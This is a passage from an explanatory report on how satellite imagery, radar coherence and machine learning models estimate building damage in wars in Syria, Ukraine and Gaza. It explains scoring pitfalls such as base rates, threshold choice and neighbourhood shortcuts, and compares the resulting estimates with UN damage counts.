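# Machine learning estimates of battle damage and wartime economic loss

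## What damage and loss estimates measure, and how they are scored

Wartime damage estimation means judging, during a war or soon after it, what the fighting has destroyed and what the destruction will cost. Estimators use satellite images, photographs, official statements and, increasingly, machine learning models that turn images into counts. They mostly work remotely because shelling, mines and closed borders keep surveyors out, and air forces usually bomb places their side does not control. Aid agencies need estimates immediately to order tents, and commanders need them to decide whether to send aircraft back. Checks on the ground come months or years later, if at all. When UNOSAT (2025), the United Nations Satellite Centre, published a count of damaged buildings in Gaza after two years of war, it warned that the analysis had "not yet been validated in the field".

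UNOSAT's analysts mark damage by eye, and many other groups check their estimates against those marks. University groups build automatic methods, often using free radar data, that can map damage across a whole country and update the map every few weeks. Newsrooms use both kinds of work. Outlook India's *New Google Earth Images Show Scale Of Gaza Destruction* (2026), for instance, presented Google Earth's new change-detection tool beside UN satellite assessments and Palestinian health data. Armed forces judge what their own strikes achieved, which they call battle damage assessment. They have drones, weapon cameras and secret intelligence that outsiders lack, but they also have a stake in the result. This report calls the civilian work building damage mapping.

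### What the numbers count

An apartment block is one building with many housing units, so a city's totals for damaged buildings and damaged homes can differ widely. In October 2025 UNOSAT counted 198,273 affected structures in Gaza, about 81% of all structures there, and estimated 320,622 damaged housing units.

Both figures come only partly from people examining images. In the method note for its previous count, UNOSAT (2025) explained that analysts grade damaged buildings as destroyed, severely damaged or moderately damaged. A distance rule then automatically adds a fourth grade, "possibly damaged", for any building within 75 metres of a crater or 15 metres of a damaged building. The October count included 23,836 structures in this grade. Excluding them lowers the total to 174,437 and the share of Gaza's structures from about 81% to about 71%.

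To convert damaged buildings into damaged housing units, UNOSAT takes the number of dwellings in each building from Palestinian statistics dating to 2017. It then counts up to 100% of the dwellings in a destroyed or severely damaged building, up to 50% in a moderately damaged one and up to 20% in a possibly damaged one.

Other organizations report different totals. The Norwegian Refugee Council's *Exposed on all sides* (2026) cites the Shelter Cluster, the group that coordinates emergency housing, for a January 2026 estimate of 320,181 damaged units. The UN's *Final Gaza Rapid Damage and Needs Assessment* gives more than 371,888 units destroyed or damaged. The UN (2026) says this assessment combines remote sensing with ground-verified data. Some of the gap may come from different counting methods, since a count of every damaged home will exceed one that includes only half the flats in a moderately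 damaged block.

Weapons are harder to count than buildings. Nobody outside the owning army knows exactly how many launchers it had, crews tow wrecks away, and a burnt decoy can look like a burnt launcher.

Armed forces distinguish physical damage, the harm to the structure itself, from functional damage, the loss of its ability to do its job. US doctrine also considers the wider system, since an air-defence network may keep working after losing one radar. Functional damage can be more or less severe than the physical damage suggests. A few craters can close a runway even if every hangar is still standing, and a bunker with one small hole in its roof may be burnt out inside. In the 1991 Gulf War, US analysts could not reliably tell commanders whether a damaged target was still usable. US officers now learn the method in the Joint Targeting School's five-day *Combat Assessment (CA) Course*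 (2026).

Civilian agencies also measure function. OCHA's *Gaza Reported Impact Snapshot 24 June 2026* (2026), from the UN's humanitarian coordination office, lists 676 health facilities, from hospitals to mobile clinics, of which 33 were fully functioning, 263 partially functioning and 380 not functioning at all. Satellite images could not have sorted them this way, because a clinic with a sound roof may have no fuel, staff or medicine.

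Monetary estimates distinguish between damage, losses and needs. The UN's assessment for Gaza estimates damage, the value of destroyed physical assets, at $35.2 billion; losses, the resulting lost income and extra costs, at $22.7 billion; and needs, the cost of recovery over ten years, at $71.4 billion. Adding damage to needs would count a destroyed house twice, once as property lost and once as property to rebuild.

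A single page can use all these units. OCHA's *Gaza Reported Impact Snapshot 26 August 2026* (2026) reports that 82% of all structures and 92% of *assessed* commercial and industrial establishments were damaged or destroyed, and that 74% of the road network was destroyed. The first percentage is for June 2026 and the other two are for October 2025. Because their denominators and dates differ, the percentages can't be averaged into one "level of destruction".

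### The evidence

The most detailed evidence comes from very-high-resolution satellite images, in which one pixel covers about 30 to 50 centimetres of ground. An analyst can make out a collapsed roof, a crater or rubble across a street. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026), a review mainly about natural disasters, notes that these images show total collapse well but partial damage badly, because the roof hides cracked façades and fallen interior floors from a camera overhead. Tall buildings also seem to lean differently when the satellite passes at another angle, which distorts comparisons of before and after. Cloud blocks the view altogether. Private companies own most of these satellites, so somebody has to order and pay for the image.

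Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellites send out radio pulses and build images from the echoes, which works day or night and in any weather, including through cloud. The European Sentinel-1 satellites do this on a regular schedule and their data are free, so university groups can map damage over large areas without buying images. Some of their maps use coherence, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how similar two radar images of the same place are. Coherence falls when a building breaks up. But Sentinel-1 images are coarse and grainy, and Cioppa and colleagues say from experience that they are not enough on their own to judge damage building by building. This is a less serious problem when the maps are used to estimate damage across a district or in total.

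Economists use night-time brightness to estimate economic activity. Some weather satellites record it in pixels several hundred metres across, which show almost nothing about any particular building. Brightness falls when power stations fail, shops shut or residents leave, but also when people black out their windows against air raids.

Photographs and video from the ground show details that satellites miss, such as building façades, serial numbers on wrecks and fires that are still burning. Investigators have to establish where and when each picture was taken, usually by matching landmarks to a map, which is harder when the landmarks have been destroyed. Coverage is uneven because people film where they live, where the phone network works and where their own side will let them publish. *How satellites can reveal the hidden impacts of war* (Heath, 2026) recommends combining satellite data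 with media reporting to bring out neglected parts of a conflict. Investigators can use each source to check the other, unless both started from the same official claim.

### From labelled examples to a count

A machine learning model for estimating damage is a formula with many adjustable numbers. It takes an image of a place, or a pair of images from before and after an attack, and gives a damage score, say between 0 and 1. To train it, researchers collect examples that people have labelled "damaged" or "intact". A computer runs the formula on these examples, compares the scores with the labels, and adjusts the numbers so that the next scores fit a little better. After many rounds, the researchers test the model on labelled examples that they held back from training.

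To turn the scores into a total, someone has to choose a threshold and count every building that scores above it as damaged. A lower threshold detects more of the real damage but also flags more intact buildings, so the published total rises even though the actual damage is the same.

Training choices also bias the results up or down. Intact buildings normally far outnumber damaged ones, and a model trained on them in those proportions may learn little about damage. *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (2025) therefore sampled the rare classes more often during training. It also favoured finding buildings over tracing their exact outlines, and accepted slightly inflated predictions. These choices are sensible for a map that shows rescuers where to look first. But a model trained on a larger share of damage than really occurs tends to give scores that are too high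 for an ordinary city, so a simple count of the buildings it flags tends to be too high as well.

### Four rates and one town

Scoring starts from reference data, the labels that researchers treat as correct. Four quantities matter.

- Recall is the share of truly damaged buildings that the method flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged buildings that really are damaged.
- The false positive rate is the share of intact buildings that the method wrongly flags.
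- The base rate is the share of all buildings that are damaged.

Recall and the false positive rate describe how a method treats each kind of building. Precision depends on the town as well:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ [recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

Take a town of 120,000 buildings, of which 1%, or 1,200, are damaged. A method with 90% recall finds 1,080 of them. Its false positive rate is only 2%, but 2% of 118,800 intact buildings is 2,376. It flags 3,456 buildings in all, and about 31% of those are really damaged. The total is nearly three times too high. Now apply the same method, with the same two rates, to towns that have suffered more:

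| Buildings truly damaged | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Total flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 (1%) | 1,080 | 2,376 | 3,456 | 31% |
| 20,000 (17%) | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 90% |
| 60,000 (50%) | 54,000 | 1,200 | 55,200 | 98% |

When half the buildings in the town are damaged, nearly every flag is correct and the estimated number of damaged buildings is 8% too low. A method tested in a heavily damaged city can therefore produce mostly false alarms in a lightly damaged one, even if the code has no errors. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) works through a more extreme case, in which one building in a thousand is damaged and the method has 98% recall and a 5% false positive rate. Fewer than two in a hundred flagged buildings are then damaged.

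In the middle row, the method misses 2,000 damaged buildings and flags 2,000 intact ones, so the errors cancel and the total is exactly right. This happens whenever precision equals recall, because the flagged total divided by the true total is always recall divided by precision. A method with both at 50% gets the total right even though half of its flags are wrong. That would be good enough for a donor who needs a budget figure, but not for a family whose compensation depends on the label of one house.

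If the two error rates are known, the total can be repaired even where the labels cannot. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026), which meets the same problem in road-crash records, credits Forman (2008) with the proof that simply counting flags gives a biased total once the base rate departs from that of the training data. Forman's correction is short:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

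In the lightly damaged town the method flags 2.88% of buildings. Subtracting the 2% false positive rate and dividing by 88% gives the correct figure of 1%. This correction is sensitive to errors in the false positive rate. If the rate in this town is really 2.5%, perhaps because of building sites or a change of season, and the estimator still uses 2%, the corrected figure is 1.56%. That is 1,875 damaged buildings instead of 1,200, an overestimate of more than half from an error of half a percentage point in the rate.

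Few test sets can measure the false positive rate that precisely. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Satellite-Based Analysis of Battle-Damaged Agricultural Fields in Ukraine* (2026) uses a test set of 108 image patches with bomb craters and 22 without. One mistake among those 22 changes the measured false positive rate by 4.5 percentage points. The mix is also unrealistic, and a program that labelled every patch "bombed" would be right 83% of the time. Map-makers in other fields correct for an unrealistic mix by re-weighting their results. *How accurate are existing land cover maps for agriculture in Sub-Saharan Africa?* (2023) rescales its sample's table of errors to match the proportion of the map that each class occupies before calculating any scores.

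A model's scores also depend on the reference data. *Rapid building damage assessment workflow* (2023) reports on a model that mapped building damage from a tornado in Rolling Fork, Mississippi. Against 250 buildings that people had labelled from the same imagery, precision was 0.96 and recall 0.74. Against Red Cross ground surveys, precision was 0.86 and recall 0.80 when both "major damage" and "destroyed" counted as damaged, and 0.84 and 0.90 when only "destroyed" did. Recall divided by precision gives the number of buildings the model marked as damaged relative to the number in the reference data, so the same map undercounts damaged buildings by 23% in the first comparison and 7% in the second, and overcounts them by 7% in the third.

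### Why one score is not enough

Cioppa and colleagues trace much of the confusion in the field to differences in the tasks researchers set their models. Some researchers train a model to detect whether a square of imagery contains a damaged building, and others to assign the square one of several damage grades. Some have the model label every pixel, and others have it outline each building and grade it. These tasks all go by the same name, but they need different labels and their scores are not comparable. Cioppa and colleagues also found studies that switch between tasks. One aims to grade buildings but trains and tests its model on pixels, and converts pixels to buildings only at the end.

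The "intact" class can be just as mixed, because a square without a damaged building may hold an undamaged building or no building at all. *Assessing the Benefits of Combining Advanced Deep Learning Techniques* (2026) reports that in a collection of drone photographs of floods, 55.6% of the images show no buildings and 33.9% show only dry ones. Suppose a model wrongly flags 6% of the images with dry buildings and none of the images without buildings. Its false positive rate over both groups is 2.3%, which understates how often it wrongly flags images of dry buildings.

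Damage grades are not directly comparable either. Cioppa and colleagues argue that "possibly damaged", a standard grade in emergency mapping, reflects an analyst's doubt more than a building's physical state. Some researchers reclassify buildings with this grade as intact. In UNOSAT's October count for Gaza, doing so lowers the share of buildings counted as damaged by ten percentage points.

On top of this the field likes to rank methods by a single number, usually F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

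F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A method with 90% recall and 60% precision has the same F1, 0.72, as one with 60% recall and 90% precision. But the first overstates the total by half and the second understates it by a third, and that difference is what matters to anyone estimating a war's damage. Cioppa and colleagues also object that F1 ignores the intact buildings a method correctly leaves alone. It changes if "intact" instead of "damaged" is treated as the class to find, and in a ruined city either choice is defensible. Middling values mean little on their own. The common alternative, the area under the ROC curve, summarises performance over all possible thresholds, whereas a published map uses one. The review proposes reporting several scores and letting the user decide which errors matter most. This is less convenient than ranking methods by a single score, but the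 base-rate arithmetic also supports it.

No score or set of scores guarantees that a model will perform well in a new place. Cioppa and colleagues know of no reliable way to predict from one dataset how a method will rank on another. They cite results from BRIGHT, a collection of images from 14 disasters. The scores measure how much the predicted damage areas overlap the true ones. Models averaged around 50% when they had labels from the disaster being assessed, and below 40% when they had none. A minimal set of labels from the new disaster made up part of the difference, raising the most robust model's score from 39.4% to 43.2%.

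## Syrian cities: training a neural network to find destroyed buildings

Early studies of automatic damage mapping often tested their models on equal numbers of damaged and intact images, which hides how much precision falls when destruction is rare. In *Monitoring War Destruction from Space Using Machine Learning*, Mueller, Groeger and colleagues (2021) instead scanned whole Syrian cities, including parks and highways, and reported precision at the actual rate of destruction.

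The researchers took 64 wartime images of Aleppo, Daraa, Deir-Ez-Zor, Hama, Homs and Raqqa from Google Earth, including 22 of Aleppo, plus one early image of each city for comparison. Each pixel is about 50 centimetres wide on the ground. They cut the images into patches of 64 by 64 pixels, each covering about 32 by 32 metres, enough for a few houses. Aleppo has more than 95,000 patches. Counting each patch once per image, the six cities have about 3 million.

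The labels came from UNOSAT, whose analysts had marked damaged buildings as points on two to four dates per city. Mueller and colleagues used only the grade "destroyed", because the lesser grades were not always visible in the images. A patch counts as destroyed if it contains at least one point with that grade. The model therefore estimates how many patches contain a destroyed building, not how many buildings were destroyed, and a patch full of severely damaged houses counts as not destroyed. *Monitoring War Destruction from Space* (Mueller, Hersh and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, adds that nobody had validated these labels in the field.

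Four survey dates at most gave the researchers few labels for training, so they added more by assuming that people rebuilt very little during the war. If UNOSAT marked a patch as destroyed in 2014, the researchers labelled it destroyed in every later image too. If a patch was still intact in 2016, they labelled it intact in every earlier image. If a patch was intact at one survey and destroyed at the next, they could not tell when it was hit, so they discarded the images in between. This gave them nearly 2.3 million labelled examples, of which about 51,000 (2.26%) show destruction. The model also trained on the same ruins in different seasons and light, and from different camera angles. Mueller and colleagues call the assumptions strong, and the method would fail in a city where residents clear and rebuild between bombardments.

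### The network and the second stage

The model is a convolutional neural network, a common design for recognising images. It takes a pre-war image and a later image of the same patch. Small filters, which are grids of adjustable numbers, slide across the images and respond to local patterns such as an edge or a rough texture. The next layer keeps only the strongest response in each small area, and further filters combine these responses into larger patterns, such as rubble. The last layers combine the results into one score.

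A second model, a random forest, then corrects the scores by combining the predictions of many simple decision trees. Its inputs are the network's scores for the patch, the patches around it, and the two dates before and the two after. A high score that appears in one image and vanishes in the next probably comes from a shadow or snow, because a ruin should still be there.

The researchers trained on 70% of the patch locations and tested on the other 30%. They report average precision, which is precision averaged over all levels of recall. A model that scored patches at random would have an average precision equal to the base rate, the share of patches that are destroyed. The network alone reached 86% on a test set with equal numbers of destroyed and other patches, but 24.5% at the real base rate.

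| City | Destroyed share of labelled patches | Network alone | With neighbouring patches | With neighbouring patches and other dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 1.83% | 16.1% | 16.9% | 35.7% |
| Daraa | 1.00% | 4.2% | 4.6% | 11.7% |
| Deir-Ez-Zor | 2.86% | 11.0% | 12.1% | 21.7% |
| Hama | 3.73% | 54.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Homs | 8.26% | 25.8% | 34.9% | 55.2% |
| Raqqa | 1.96% | 12.8% | 17.4% | 32.1% |
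| All six | 2.26% | 24.5% | 28.7% | 42.5% |

*The last three columns give average precision, from Mueller and colleagues.*

Overall, neighbouring patches added about 4 percentage points and other dates about 14. Neighbours helped most in Hama and Homs, where the destruction was concentrated in certain districts, and hardly at all in Aleppo. Daraa's score is low mostly because only 1% of its patches were destroyed. The area under its ROC curve, which does not depend on that share, is 0.89, close to the average for all six cities. In Deir-Ez-Zor the area is 0.80, so the model was worse there at telling destroyed patches from the rest.

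With a strict threshold, Mueller and colleagues found half of the destroyed patches and wrongly flagged 2.5% of the others. If 2.26% of all patches are destroyed, about 32% of the flagged patches would be destroyed ones, and the total flagged would be nearly 60% too high. With a looser threshold, they found 80% of the destroyed patches and wrongly flagged 17% of the others, which would make the total about eight times the true number.

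In the 2020 version, with the threshold set for 50% recall, the model flagged 21,777 of the city's roughly 40,000 patches, more than half, in the last image of Homs. Mueller and colleagues concluded that Homs had suffered more destruction than Aleppo. But according to UNOSAT's labels, the destroyed share in Homs was about 8%. Some of the difference could be damage that occurred after UNOSAT's last survey, but many false alarms in one unusual image seem at least as likely an explanation.

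The model did better on two outside checks. UNOSAT had not labelled military areas, including part of Aleppo's Ramouse district. The model gave low scores there in June 2016 and high ones in September, after heavy attacks had visibly wrecked the buildings. The researchers also compared the scores with 731 bombings that the Live Universal Awareness Map project had located from reports. In patches with a reported bombing, scores rose by 29% to 37% of their average level, depending on the version of the second stage.

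The scores probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. The test patches are mixed in with the training patches, in the same images of the same cities, so the test does not show how the model would do in a new city. The second stage also relies on later images, which do not yet exist for the latest strike in an ongoing war.

The researchers estimate that labelling all 3 million patches by hand would have cost about $200,000. They still recommend using the model to pick out places for people to check, especially where less than 1% of a city is destroyed. They also warn against publishing such data in some conflicts, because an armed group that wants to drive people out may welcome news of the destruction.

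### Learning from disasters

Because few public collections of war damage exist, many research groups start from xBD (Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues, 2019), a set of satellite images taken before and after 19 natural disasters. Annotators outlined every building on the earlier image, laid the outlines over the later one and gave each building one of four grades: no damage, minor damage, major damage or destroyed. Disaster experts reviewed random samples, found that 2–3% of the labels were wrong, and corrected them. Gupta and colleagues count 850,736 building annotations. Their breakdown by grade adds up to exactly half that number, evidently because each building appears in both images. About three quarters of the buildings have no damage.

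None of the 19 disasters is a war, and the damage grades reflect this. For example, a building surrounded by water is graded as having minor damage, and one covered in mud is graded as destroyed. According to *A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset* (2024), the standard test images also come from disasters that are already in the training data. A high score on xBD therefore tells us how well a model maps damage in other parts of a disaster it was trained on, but much less about how well it would map damage in Mariupol.

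*Building Damage Assessment in Conflict Zones* (Risso, Goffi and colleagues, 2025) assesses damage in Mariupol using two images of the city, from July 2021 and August 2022. The team labelled 6,310 buildings. Of these labels, 2,405 came from UNOSAT's points, and civil engineers graded the remaining buildings by eye. The team first tested four networks from the winning entry in xView2, the competition built on xBD, without retraining them. They then retrained the networks on three quarters of the mapped area and tested them on the remaining quarter.

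When the task was only to separate damaged from undamaged buildings, the disaster-trained networks had F1 scores of 56–60% without retraining, and the best retrained network reached 69%. With three grades of damage, the scores were 38–47% without retraining and up to 59% with it. Retraining helped most with moderate damage, on which the networks scored 31–42% without it and 67–72% with it. But the largest network, SENet, got slightly worse on both tasks after retraining, probably because it had too little data for its size and fitted the training examples too closely.

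Once local labels were available, the disaster data added little. A network trained only on Mariupol scored 56% with three damage grades, and one trained first on the xBD disaster data and then on Mariupol scored 59%. With two grades, the difference was one percentage point.

In *Efficient Fine-Tuning For Building Damage Assessment with High-Resolution Optical Satellite Imagery* (2026), Gapp, Henry and colleagues extended the test to six Ukrainian areas: Bakhmut, Hostomel-Irpin, Lysychansk, Mariupol, Rubizhne and Sievierodonetsk. They labelled 5,075 buildings and used a newer model, trained on xBD and on artificial images. The model's combined score, weighted 30% for finding buildings and 70% for grading their damage, was 0.79 on xBD and between 0.30 and 0.48 in the Ukrainian areas. The model still found buildings fairly well, but its grading score fell from 0.76 to between 0.17 and 0.42.

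Gapp and colleagues then fine-tuned the model, that is, continued its training on Ukrainian examples. They used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the existing weights *W*₀ and trains only a small correction made of two narrow matrices:

*W* = *W*₀ + *s* × *W*↓*W*↑

Here *s* sets the size of the correction. Since the two matrices contain far fewer numbers than *W*₀, training is quick and needs few labels. When the team fine-tuned the model on five areas and tested it on the sixth, the combined score rose to 0.59–0.67 in every area except Hostomel-Irpin. There it rose only from 0.35 to 0.41, because the model confused major damage with destruction in a cluster of small industrial buildings with metal roofs.

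A few labels from the target city also improved the grading substantially. In Mariupol, 12 labelled buildings per grade, which take about half an hour to label, raised the grading score from 0.13 to 0.49. Using all the available training labels raised it to 0.60.

Scores for some damage grades fell even as the overall score improved. In Rubizhne, the F1 for destroyed buildings fell from 0.76 with the original model to 0.43 after training on the other five areas. The researchers chose their areas to balance the damage grades, so the scores do not measure how many false alarms the model would raise across a whole, mostly intact city.

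### Judging a house by its street

Damage tends to cluster, so a model can score well by judging a building from its surroundings. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbourhood Shortcuts in Building Damage Assessment from Very-High-Resolution Satellite Imagery*, tested nine models for this. All nine had similar overall scores on the xBD dataset. The researchers then looked separately at buildings whose damage status differs from that of their neighbours within about 30 metres. These make up only 3.6% of the test buildings, so they barely affect the overall score. The models missed between a third and a half of the damaged buildings that stood among intact ones, and wrongly flagged 22–43% of the intact buildings that stood among damaged ones.

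To rule out the possibility that lone damaged buildings are simply harder to recognise, Guo and colleagues cut 500 damaged and 500 intact buildings out of the images and pasted them, unchanged, onto empty ground in other neighbourhoods. They ran seven of the models on the results, leaving out floods because the water around a building is part of the definition of flood damage. The models flagged only 11–23% of the damaged buildings moved to intact neighbourhoods, but 73–87% of the intact buildings moved to ruined ones. When the researchers erased buildings from damaged surroundings, the models still reported damage at 56–89% of the empty spots.

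A model given only the building and a four-pixel rim made nearly the same predictions before and after the move, which is evidence that the pasting itself did not confuse the models. Even this model missed 38–46% of the destroyed buildings that actually stood alone. Hiding the neighbours solves only part of the problem, because isolated ruins are rare in the training data and may look different from a flattened block.

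The remedy keeps the existing model unchanged and adds two more. One receives only the building and its narrow rim. The other also receives the surroundings, but in half of its training examples the researchers replaced them with those of another building, so that the surroundings predicted the right answer poorly. For each grade, the method multiplies the probabilities from the three models, then picks the grade with the largest product. Suppose two models put the chance of damage at 70% and the third puts it at 5%. The product for "damaged" is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.05, or about 0.02, and for "intact" it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.95, or about 0.09. The method therefore picks "intact", because the third model's probability is more extreme than the other two.

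With this addition, the share of intact buildings flagged after being moved to a ruined neighbourhood fell from 73–87% to 27–44%, and overall scores rose slightly. The improvement on real buildings was smaller and uneven. The models left 68–80% of lone intact buildings unflagged, up from 57–78%. They found 59–66% of lone damaged buildings, compared with 50–68% before, but this share fell for three of the nine models.

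The risk of a false alarm for a lone intact house in a ruined street is therefore lower, but still between a fifth and a third. A lone damaged building in an intact street remains easy to miss. False alarms inflate the count of damaged buildings in flattened districts, while missed buildings lower it where missiles hit scattered buildings across a large city. Excluding floods, only 10% of damaged buildings in xBD have mostly intact surroundings, compared with 43% in the Turkish town of İslahiye after the 2023 earthquakes. One leading model found 1.4% of the destroyed buildings there, and 32% with the remedy. Guo and colleagues have not yet tested war damage, where they expect isolated damage to be "the rule rather than the exception".

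Their result also casts doubt on part of the Syrian method. Adding the scores of neighbouring patches raised average precision in Homs and Hama because destruction there was clustered, but it could lower the score of a single ruin in an intact district. Comparing dates does not carry this risk, and it was the more useful step in Syria.

### Keeping an analyst in the process

Cioppa and colleagues note that experts still make most rapid damage maps by eye. *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes a web platform of the same name, from Microsoft's AI for Good lab, that reduces this labour. An analyst labels a small part of each new image, and the platform trains a small model for that image alone, rather than relying on one model for every disaster. This avoids the loss of accuracy seen in the Ukrainian tests. The platform needs existing building footprints but no image from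 before the disaster.

HASTE offers the analyst two methods. In the slower one, the analyst draws around some damaged and intact buildings, and HASTE trains a network that labels every pixel, which takes one to two hours per round. HASTE then calculates what fraction of each footprint is damaged. The quicker method uses a general-purpose vision model that has already turned each building into a list of numbers. The analyst clicks on a few buildings to label them, a simple formula scores the others within seconds, and the analyst can add more labels where the scores look wrong. In tests on xBD, the quicker method with 10% of the labels did slightly better than a conventional network trained on all of them.

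The analyst can also check the result by labeling a separate sample of buildings, which HASTE uses to calculate precision and recall and to estimate the total with a margin of error. After Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in October 2025, the sample for Montego Bay gave a recall of 86% and a precision of 71%, so a plain count of flagged buildings would have been about a fifth too high. The published estimate was 18,000 damaged buildings, with a 95% confidence interval of 15,000 to 20,000. In Black River, clouds hid 65,000 of the 110,000 footprints, and HASTE marked those as unknown instead of intact.

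The margin of error covers only part of the uncertainty, because the analyst usually labels the sample from the same kind of overhead image the model uses and so misses the same hidden damage. An outside team checked the lab's damage map for the 2023 earthquake in Turkey, made with a forerunner of HASTE, against the recorded condition of health facilities. The map wrongly flagged 6% of undamaged facilities but found only 43% of the damaged ones, partly because the method ignores rubble that falls outside a building's outline.

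By mid-2026, HASTE and its forerunners had been used in 31 emergencies, including earthquakes, storms, floods and fires, but Robinson and colleagues list no wars among them. Mapping a long war would require new labels for image after image, and a way to compare the resulting maps. The lab faced a small version of this problem when it mapped Toamasina, Madagascar, after a cyclone in February 2026. Many buildings that appeared damaged in its February map appeared undamaged in the March map. Residents may have repaired them, or the two models may have disagreed, and the maps alone could not show which.

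## Gaza: measuring damage by radar and comparing it with UN counts

Scher and Van Den Hoek (2025), in *Active InSAR monitoring of building damage in Gaza during the Israel-Hamas War*, used Sentinel-1 radar images to track the destruction almost weekly for a year. They detected damage from drops in coherence, the similarity between two radar images of the same place. They could track it this often because they applied one fixed rule to every image and needed no labels to find damage, whereas HASTE trains a new model for every image.

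### Coherence

Sentinel-1 records the strength of the echo for every pixel and its phase, which is the point in its cycle at which the returning wave arrives. The waves are 5.6 centimetres long, so a wall that moves 1.4 centimetres towards the satellite changes the phase of its echo by half a cycle. Echoes from walls, railings and water tanks mix within a pixel. The mixture looks random, but it is almost the same on the next pass if nothing has moved.

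Sica, Pulella and Schmitt (2026), in *Beyond Backscatter*, give the standard formula:

coherence = |Σ *z*₁*z*₂\*| ÷ √(Σ|*z*₁|² × Σ|*z*₂|²)

Here *z*₁ and *z*₂ are complex numbers that hold a pixel's strength and phase in the first and second image. The asterisk reverses the sign of the phase, so each product *z*₁*z*₂\* holds the change in phase between the two images. The sums run over a small window of neighbouring pixels.

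Each product can be drawn as an arrow whose angle is the phase change. In a window of four pixels, all with strength 1, the bottom of the fraction is 4. If all four phases change by 20 degrees, the arrows line up, their sum has length 4 and the coherence is 1. If three phases are unchanged and the fourth turns by 180 degrees, the sum is 3 − 1 = 2 and the coherence is 0.5. If the changes are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the arrows cancel and the coherence is 0. A collapsing building scrambles the phases in roughly this last way.

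Many harmless things also lower coherence. Sica and colleagues write coherence as a product of factors, including electronic noise, the satellite's exact position, vegetation and changes on the ground. If noise contributes 0.9, position 0.9 and changes on the ground 0.6, the coherence is about 0.49. A single low value is therefore weak evidence of bombing, and it is more useful to check whether the value is low for that pixel.

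### From radar images to a count of buildings

For each of 61 wartime images, Scher and Van Den Hoek calculated the coherence with about two dozen pre-war images and averaged the results at every pixel. They then took a pre-war image from about a year earlier, in the same season and from nearly the same point in orbit, and paired it with other pre-war images in the same way. This second set of pairs shows how coherent each pixel normally is and how much that varies. They matched the time gaps in the two sets because coherence fades as images get further apart in time, even where nothing has happened.

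A pixel counts as damaged if its average coherence has dropped by more than a fixed amount and also by more than twice its own normal variation:

*z* = (wartime average − pre-war average) ÷ pre-war standard deviation < −2

Suppose the required drop is fixed at 0.2. A pixel in a dense concrete district has a pre-war average of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and falls to 0.40. The drop is 0.29 and *z* is −5.8, so the pixel is flagged. A pixel at the edge of an orchard has a pre-war average of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.16, and falls to 0.16. The drop is the same, but *z* is only −1.8. The researchers exclude pixels this variable from the start, because a drop of the required size could be ordinary fluctuation.

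This is statistical change detection. It averages and subtracts radar measurements and applies cut-offs set by people. It doesn't use a neural network or any other model trained on examples of destroyed buildings.

To measure the rule's false alarm rate, the researchers also ran it on images from about two years before the war, when any flag had to be wrong. Some flags came from building sites, where owners had finished roofs or added solar panels between the two sets of images. The researchers also checked part of southern Israel without extensive damage. Coherence there hardly changed during the war, so weather or a satellite fault probably didn't cause the sharp drop in coherence in Gaza.

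The last step uses the flagged pixels to count damaged buildings. Volunteers had traced 330,079 building footprints from pre-war images, and a building counts as damaged if flagged pixels cover at least 99% of its footprint. Each pixel is 40 metres wide and covers 1,600 square metres, ten times the area of an average building in Gaza. A flagged pixel therefore adds every building that lies wholly inside it, whether or not it was hit, while a ruined house that straddles a flagged and an unflagged pixel is not counted. Scher and Van Den Hoek argue that the pixel size suits the weapons, since a Mark 82 bomb, one of the types most used in Gaza, can collapse most buildings within 31 metres. This argument is reasonable for air strikes but weaker for tank fire or the demolition of a single house.

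By the end of October 2024, the method had marked 191,263 buildings, or 57.9% of the total, as likely damaged or destroyed. The share ranged from 46.2% in Deir al-Balah to 73.9% in Gaza City. Another 47,516 building footprints (14.4%) lie in areas where the method cannot work, mostly farmland and sparse settlement, and count as undamaged in the 57.9% figure. Among the buildings the method could monitor, the share is 67.8%.

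The timing of the detected damage fits the known course of the war. In the first six weeks, the researchers detected about 2,300 newly damaged buildings a day. The rate fell by 78% around the ceasefire of 24–30 November 2023. It would probably have fallen further, but the nearest satellite passes were on 22 and 29 November, so the interval included two days of fighting. In Rafah, the share of buildings damaged rose from 17.8% in mid-March 2024 to 40.9% less than two months after the ground invasion of 6 May.

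### What the 92.5% measures

In the monitored areas, the radar rule detected 86.2% of UNOSAT's damage points. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure ("We detect 92.5% of damage labels"), but the methods section shows that this is the overall agreement across two runs on the same points. It averages the 86.2% recall from the wartime run with the 98.8% of points that the rule correctly left unflagged in the peacetime run. Recall is 74.8% over all UNOSAT points, including those in areas where the method cannot work.

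Even the 74.8% figure pools twelve sets of image dates, so it counts a building damaged early repeatedly. Against UNOSAT's points for 15 October 2023, recall was only 45%. The method therefore missed more than half of the damage UNOSAT's analysts marked in the first weeks, when news editors and aid agencies had the least other information. Recall rose to 62% by late November and 79% by September 2024. Later images give the rule more chances to flag a building, and by then whole districts were in ruins, which large pixels detect more easily.

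The false positive rate of 1.2% needs similar care because it was measured in peacetime. It includes errors caused by construction and changing crops, but not those caused by an intact house sharing a pixel with a ruin, rubble pushed against a standing wall, or a street torn up by tanks. Nobody has measured the wartime rate, because that would require a reliable list of buildings that were still intact.

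### Early disbelief and the joint comparison of 2024

The first radar map came out within seven days of the start of the war. Van Den Hoek told the geographer Deen Sharp in December 2025 that updates went to about 250 journalists and aid workers, once within four hours of an image becoming available. In an interview for *Satellite Monitoring Project Reveals Scope of Gaza Destruction* (Pultarova, 2025), he recalls getting "a lot of pushback" because people did not want to believe there could be so much damage.

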